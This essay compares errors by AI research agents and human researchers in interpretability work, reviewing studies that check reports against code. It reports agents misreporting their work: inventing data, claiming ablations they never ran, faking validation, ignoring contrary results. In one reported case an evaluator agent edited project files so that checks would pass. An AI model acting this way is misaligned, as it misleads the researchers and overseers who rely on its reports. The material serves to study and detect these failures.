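Errors should be less independent between copies of one model than between different models, because the copies share every gap and false belief from their training. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed of their final training. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to the panel increased the effective number of votes by only 0.11.

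Repeated runs of an agent are closer still, since they use the same weights and differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as one that a model repeats, in meaning if not in wording, in all of 15 random samples. Looking for disagreement among the samples can't reveal such an error. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a common method based on disagreement did worse than chance at detecting these errors, although it worked well on inconsistent ones. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where its samples mostly agreed.

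Copies of an agent don't always reach the same answer, however. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses about market quality on the same stock-exchange data and got different results. Written reviews by other AI systems hardly reduced the spread. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which varied the model and the framing of the prompt, found that separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. Haklay and colleagues also report substantial differences between runs of their interpretability systems.

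These results are consistent with correlated errors if each run's error has one part that varies between runs, for example because the agent chose a different test, and another that all runs share. Averaging over many runs reduces only the varying part. Wide disagreement shows that the varying part is large, but doesn't show how large the shared part is. In the finance study, many analyses were defensible and none was clearly best, which left room for variation. A famous circuit has one well-known answer, so runs are probably more likely to agree. If so, agreement will be most common when the model remembers the published answer, which is also when agreement is least informative.

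A result that disagrees with the answer an agent remembers deserves more attention than one that agrees, because the agent's prior knowledge makes disagreement less likely. The disagreement may still come from a bug or a weak test, so it is a reason to run another experiment rather than to replace the label.

A second opinion from a different model helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three models in the last row of the table gave the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, because the small models were much less accurate. Collecting new evidence avoids this trade-off. Haklay and colleagues did this for head 2.6 by measuring its attention on 150 new passages, and that measurement doesn't depend on what Claude remembered.

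## Research reports by humans and agents checked against their code

Rerunning an agent's code also gives evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent remembered. Bai and colleagues reran the code from their 30 interpretability projects and compared each report with what its code computes. Because a human expert and another agent both checked the reports, the study also recorded reviewers' errors.

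### One checklist for thirty projects

In ten of the projects, an agent tried to replicate a published finding, such as the indirect-object circuit. In ten more, an agent worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write a given number of words. The other ten are code repositories for papers by human researchers, including the one for ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model.

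The checklist consists of yes-or-no items. The coherence items check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code carries out every step of the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, the researcher justified the main choices, and the report gives error bars or a significance test. The reproducibility items check whether the code runs and computes what it should. A new session of the model also repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and its numbers must fall within 5% of the originals. The last few items test whether the finding or method carries over to at least one other model, example or task.

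MechEvalAgent, an evaluator agent that runs on Claude Code, went through the list three times per project, and an item passed only if it passed all three times. One human expert went through the same list once.

| | Agent replications | Agent work on open questions | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that report no statistical uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 40% |
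| Agreement between evaluator and human expert | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Human expert's time per project | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but this figure depends heavily on the number of items. A project with an independent 75% chance of passing each of ten items would have a 94% chance of failing at least one.

The average pass rates differ by only three or four points, but this doesn't show that agents are nearly as reliable as people. Every item has the same weight, so a redundant block of code counts as much as a false conclusion. The groups were also scored on different items. Only the agents had to follow instructions, and the replications did relatively well at this. All the failures to generalize were in human repositories, partly because these often contain demonstration code for one architecture.

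Failed code is also hard to compare. Agents often hit an error early in a notebook, such as a wrong array shape, and fixed it in a later block but left the failed block in the file. A person would normally delete it before publishing. The item on redundant code is doubtful too, because the human experts agreed with the evaluator on it in only 30% to 40% of projects. When an agent copied a block to run it on new inputs instead of writing a function, the evaluator counted the copy as redundant and the experts did not.

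The clearest difference is that all twenty agent projects left out statistical uncertainty, compared with four of the ten human ones. If both groups were equally likely to omit it, the chance that all six projects that reported it would be human ones is about 1 in 2,800. But leading machine-learning conferences ask authors about statistical significance, so the human researchers had an outside reason to include error bars. The agents might well include them if asked. Unsubmitted human drafts would make a fairer comparison than published work.

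### Conclusions that contradict the results

The agent that replicated the indirect-object study isolated the circuit it had found and measured how much of GPT-2's logit difference remained. Wang and colleagues' circuit retained 87% in their version of this test. The agent's circuit retained −4.2%, which means it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The agent nevertheless concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

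The agent carried out all five steps of its plan, including the test, but disregarded the test's result. It may have chosen the wrong heads, or its ablation code may have had a bug, but neither error would support the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer.

Another agent looked for a circuit that handles questions with no answer in the text. It also ablated random components, which is a sensible control. Ablating the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components, but the agent still presented the circuit as important. It also gave no explicit reason for the circuit's size.

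Like Claude Opus 5 with its Portuguese feature, both agents ran an informative test and then ignored the result. This also happens in other fields. In *Position* (2026), 15 agents looked for a way to tell particles apart by the timing of their signals, and four defended their method with physical arguments that their own data contradicted. One agent in the study rejected a false claim that the researchers had planted in its prompt, then made three claims that its own tables contradict.

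Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (Bissell, Byun and Balsam, 2025) describes the same tendency from daily use. Goodfire is an interpretability company that developed Scribe, the notebook tool on which Bai and colleagues built their research agent. The three researchers found their agents "biased toward optimism". The agents took shortcuts such as inventing data, put a positive spin on weak results, and mistook bugs for breakthroughs. The researchers give examples of these errors in interpretability work but don't report how often they occur.

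One of Goodfire's examples of spin is an agent that called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of a method's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it flags. If half of all cases are real, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so a method that scores 0.5 is worse than that. If only one case in a hundred is real, flagging everything gives 0.02, and 0.5 would be a respectable result. The agent's claim is a clear error only if real cases were common, and Goodfire doesn't say whether they were. In another example, an agent's write-up emphasized the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. This is cherry-picking, and an agent that runs many tests has more chances to do it.

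Human researchers in interpretability have often overclaimed too, and Nanda says that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" in research without good grounding. In the human cases described so far, the evidence usually favoured the conclusion, but the conclusion went too far. The neuron's top sentences did share a theme, and the edit did change the model's answer. The two agents, however, contradicted a number that their own code had just produced. Their error is of the same kind and occurs at the same step, but their examples are cruder. This difference may come partly from peer review. A person could also contradict their own results, but a reviewer who reads those results would probably notice, so such papers are less likely to be published.

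### Twenty examples out of a whole dataset

An agent that replicated a study of acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's. The report didn't mention that its code computed this figure on only the first 20 examples. When the evaluator followed the written instructions and used the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The human expert found nothing wrong with the project.

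The full dataset gave a better result than the subset, so an agent that wanted to impress its readers would have had no reason to stop at 20. The agent may have set the limit to save time while testing its code and never removed it, but Bai and colleagues don't establish the reason.

The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 is also too small to mean much. If each example contributes one point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85. A second sample of 20 could easily have fallen outside the evaluator's 5% tolerance even if both agents had done everything right. The more serious problem is that a reader would assume 0.66 came from the whole dataset and trust it far more than 20 examples justify. None of the agents reported an error bar, which would have shown how imprecise the estimate was.

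Agents make this error elsewhere too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that run machine-learning projects from start to finish. It found that the systems sometimes did not disclose in their papers that they had used only a sample of the data for evaluation, or data they had made up.

A human precedent in interpretability is harder to find. Bai and colleagues describe no example from the ten human repositories, and the published corrections discussed earlier concern interpretations or methods. This is weak evidence that people don't use undisclosed subsets, because a reader can discover one only by reading the code, and few reviewers do.

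### Experiments that are missing from the code

The human repositories had different gaps. A paper on removing a concept from a language model reports how well the method resists attempts to recover the concept and what probes detect in the model's activations, but its repository contains no code for either experiment. In the repository for a study of how models track what characters in a story believe, one notebook doesn't open because the file is missing its closing brackets.

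Agents' reports also describe experiments that are missing from their code. In an early account of the project, *MechEvalAgent* (2025), Bai, Holtzman and Tan write that an agent claimed to have run ablation studies when its code showed that it had not. It also claimed causal validation but used non-causal checks. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan gives an example from the indirect-object task, where the agent's "validation" of a component only checked whether it was on the list of allowed components, without running the model.

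Missing code supports different conclusions in human and agent reports, even though it looks the same on a checklist. Human researchers choose what to put in a repository after they finish the work. If code is missing, the result is harder to check, but they most likely ran the experiment and never uploaded the script. An agent usually does all its work in one folder, so if a reported ablation is absent from both the folder and the log, the agent almost certainly didn't run it.

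The false validation is worse than the uninformative test of the spam MLP, which at least involved the network. A list lookup passes every component on the list, whatever the component does. Bai, Holtzman and Tan think their agents know terms such as "ablation" and "patching" without knowing what the procedures involve. HyVE's agents did carry out real interventions when their instructions required it, so this may depend on the model and prompt.

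Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a similar fault in newer models. They asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers in physics, chemistry and related fields, along directions that scientists had proposed. One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four types of function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, but copied the list of experiments from the faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' logs by hand and found overly lenient self-checking of this sort in 58.

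Of the 135 papers the agents wrote, 68 falsely reported work as completed and 90 described something other than what the code does. No human papers went through the same check. The results varied greatly by model. GPT-6 Astra had no mismatch between paper and code in its 15 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a mismatch in every one of its 15. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for caution about its own score.

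### Invented data

Goodfire's agents sometimes generated synthetic data when a bug kept them from producing real results. One agent that couldn't download a dataset said it would instead draw the trend "that we'd expect to see for this task".

The agent's error was making up the measurement, not using synthetic data. Interpretability researchers routinely make up their input, for example from sentence templates, because it lets them control what varies, but they then measure what the model does with it.

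Studies in other fields describe how this happens with agents. In *PRBench* (2026), agents asked to reproduce physics papers regularly wrote plausible simulation code, found that it crashed or ran too slowly, and then filled the output file with rough approximations or numbers typed in by hand. In *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), agents working on earth science filled variables with random numbers after a download failed, and gave the variables names that suggested a climate model's output.

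Estimates of how often results are invented seem to conflict. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), every model tested invented data in all three scenarios that supplied an empty file. In one scenario, the file held nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found hard-coded results in only 2 of 135 papers, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) calls invented results rare.

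The first study gave agents an empty file, which made the task impossible, so it measures what agents do when they have no data. The other studies measure how often agents invent results over the whole course of ordinary projects, in which most of the data exists. Interpretability is closer to these ordinary projects, because an agent with a working copy of the model can nearly always produce real activations. It should seldom have reason to invent results, except when its code fails.

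*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that wrote up results and then revised the paper in response to a reviewer. When the reviewer asked for a further experiment, the agent tended to make up the result. An explicit instruction not to invent data didn't prevent this unless the agent also received enough detail about the real experiments. One of Goodfire's remedies is a second agent that criticizes the first one's output. If this critic asks for a missing ablation that the first agent can't run, the first agent may make up the result.

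People invented data long before agents did, as *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) points out. Bai and colleagues mention a professor at a leading university who lost her post over manipulated behavioural data. In interpretability, however, none of the corrections and critiques discussed here describes a person inventing a result. By this comparison's definition, the error therefore counts as new to the field, though not to science. That label is especially provisional because people who invent data try to hide it.

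The agent in Goodfire's example may have been careless rather than fraudulent. Misconduct requires an intention to deceive, and the agent wrote down what it was doing. Its figure looks more like a placeholder, such as the dummy values programmers use to test a chart before they have the real numbers, which a person could forget to replace. The empty file is harder to explain this way, because Claude reported loading rows that did not exist. An agent's stated reason is also not reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour.

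A false figure is equally false to the reader whatever the reason for it, but the reason affects how to catch the error. People who falsify data usually conceal how they did it, so investigators have to look for statistical oddities. The agents mostly left the code that generated the numbers in their files, so the developers in *From FAIR to AWARE* could add an automatic check that stops any program that fills a result variable with random numbers. The check has already caught some such programs.

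### Real numbers under the wrong label

Most of the wrong numbers in agents' papers are real results that the agents mislabeled. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to trace 256 numbers in 18 of the papers from *Into the Unknown* to the agents' result files. Of these numbers, 211 were results rather than settings, and 53 of the 211 had no proper support. The files did contain 47 of the 53, but as the result of something else. An agent might report a standard deviation as an average, a single run as the average of several, or the baseline's score as the new method's. The other six were not in the files, though an agent may have computed some of them without saving them.

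One of the interpretability projects contains an error of the same type. An agent studying how a model handles instructions in several languages reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over all tasks, but the value came from the translation task alone. The human expert noticed this, but the evaluating agent did not.

Human researchers mislabel numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 significance values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. The check compares numbers within a paper but can't trace them to the original data, so its rate is not comparable with the agents' rate.

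Papers about this problem contain similar slips. The appendix to Bai and colleagues' paper gives three averages for the number of issues per project that only the evaluator found, and they add up to 4.57. For 30 projects that makes 137, but the paper's total for such issues is 51. The evaluator and the human experts found 138 failures between them, so the averages probably count all failures and are mislabelled. In *Into the Unknown*, one passage states that GPT-5.6 Sol is the only agent with papers that pass the integrity check, but the main results list three such agents. The same part of the paper refers to 105 submissions, which is what seven agents would have produced, so it seems to be left over from an earlier version. Neither slip affects the main findings, but they show how easily any author can give a correct number the wrong description without noticing.

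### Bugs read as findings

Goodfire's agents also accepted results that should have made them suspicious, such as an accuracy of 100% that came from a mistake in the code. Human researchers studying ROME have mistaken a bug for a finding. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that editing certain single facts with ROME left the whole model unusable. These "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about a thousand times as far as ordinary edits did. They occurred even when the fact was the first one edited, so accumulated damage could not explain them. The paper concluded that they were "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

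Two months later, *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the disabling edits to the published code. ROME's update uses a vector that represents the subject of the fact, and the code used different versions of this vector in different parts of the same equation. When the code used one version throughout, the disabling edits disappeared, and the model degraded much less over long series of edits.

The earlier conclusion was reasonable, because the researchers had excluded the most obvious alternative and the bug was in code that others had written and many had used. An accuracy of 100% is a much clearer warning sign. Still, both cases involve the same mistake of attributing something the code produced to the model or method. Nobody has counted how often human researchers or agents make this mistake.

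Checking a report against its code can miss a bug if the evaluator only reruns the code. ROME's code ran and produced the numbers in the papers, so rerunning it would have reproduced the disabling edits and confirmed the wrong conclusion. Finding the bug required comparing the code with the equation, which is one item on Bai and colleagues' checklist and probably the hardest to judge.

### How reviewers err

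The human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The evaluating agent found 67 of these and 51 others, for a total of 118. If the experts and the agent had searched independently, these figures would imply about 153 failures (87 × 118 / 67), including 15 that neither found. The true number could be higher, because some errors are easy for everyone to see and others are hard for everyone. It could also be lower, because some of the 51 failures that only the agent reported are disputes about what counts as redundant code.

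The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because the agent checked each item three times and the human expert checked it once. An item counted as failed if the agent failed it in any run. If the agent wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time in each run, it would do so at least once in three runs 14% of the time. When the researchers counted only failures that appeared in at least two runs, agreement with the human experts rose to 89.4%. As a baseline for such figures, two reviewers who each passed 75% of items at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

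The human experts were less thorough about anything that required running code, and their explanations were vaguer. For the circuit that did less damage than a random one, the expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. The work took more than two hours per project on average, and conference reviewers would rarely spend that long on the code.

In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the project's source files so that it could give a pass, although its instructions forbade this. At other times it ran only selected functions instead of rerunning all the code, or changed the code it had copied without saying so. Bai and colleagues describe the agent as reluctant to give negative feedback and say it used any ambiguity in the checklist to award a pass. In response, they blocked write access, tracked every change to the files and added another agent to verify the replication.

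People who replicate a study often have to repair its code before it will run, which is legitimate if they report it. An unreported repair removes the fault that the reviewer was supposed to find. No human reviewer in the study made an unreported repair, though nobody monitored their files in the same way.

The evaluator was too lenient or too strict depending on the evidence it had. When the researchers gave it only the written report, or the code without permission to run it, the evaluator marked far too many items as failed, and its agreement with the human experts fell to about 45%.

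Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested reviewers on a narrower task. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the numbers that their annotators had traced, with the same evidence. It accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. A simple program that compares the words around a number in the paper with those around it in the result files accepted only about half of the supported numbers, but just 7 of all 53 unsupported ones. When the human annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing his earlier answers, he agreed with himself on 15.

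The choice of reviewer can matter more than such slips. Using the same checklist on 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed 6 for integrity and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each judge was highly consistent when it repeated its assessment, so the gap comes from different standards, not chance. Both ranked the developers' agents in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible than either pass rate.

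The expert judgments that Bai and colleagues used as a standard have their own weaknesses. The experts were three of the paper's authors, judging a system they had built. They rated the quality of the evaluator's findings above 4.7 out of 5, after seeing its explanations. Only one expert assessed each project. A second assessment of even ten projects would have shown how often experts disagree. Without that measure, 80% agreement with the evaluator could be close to the best possible or well short of it.
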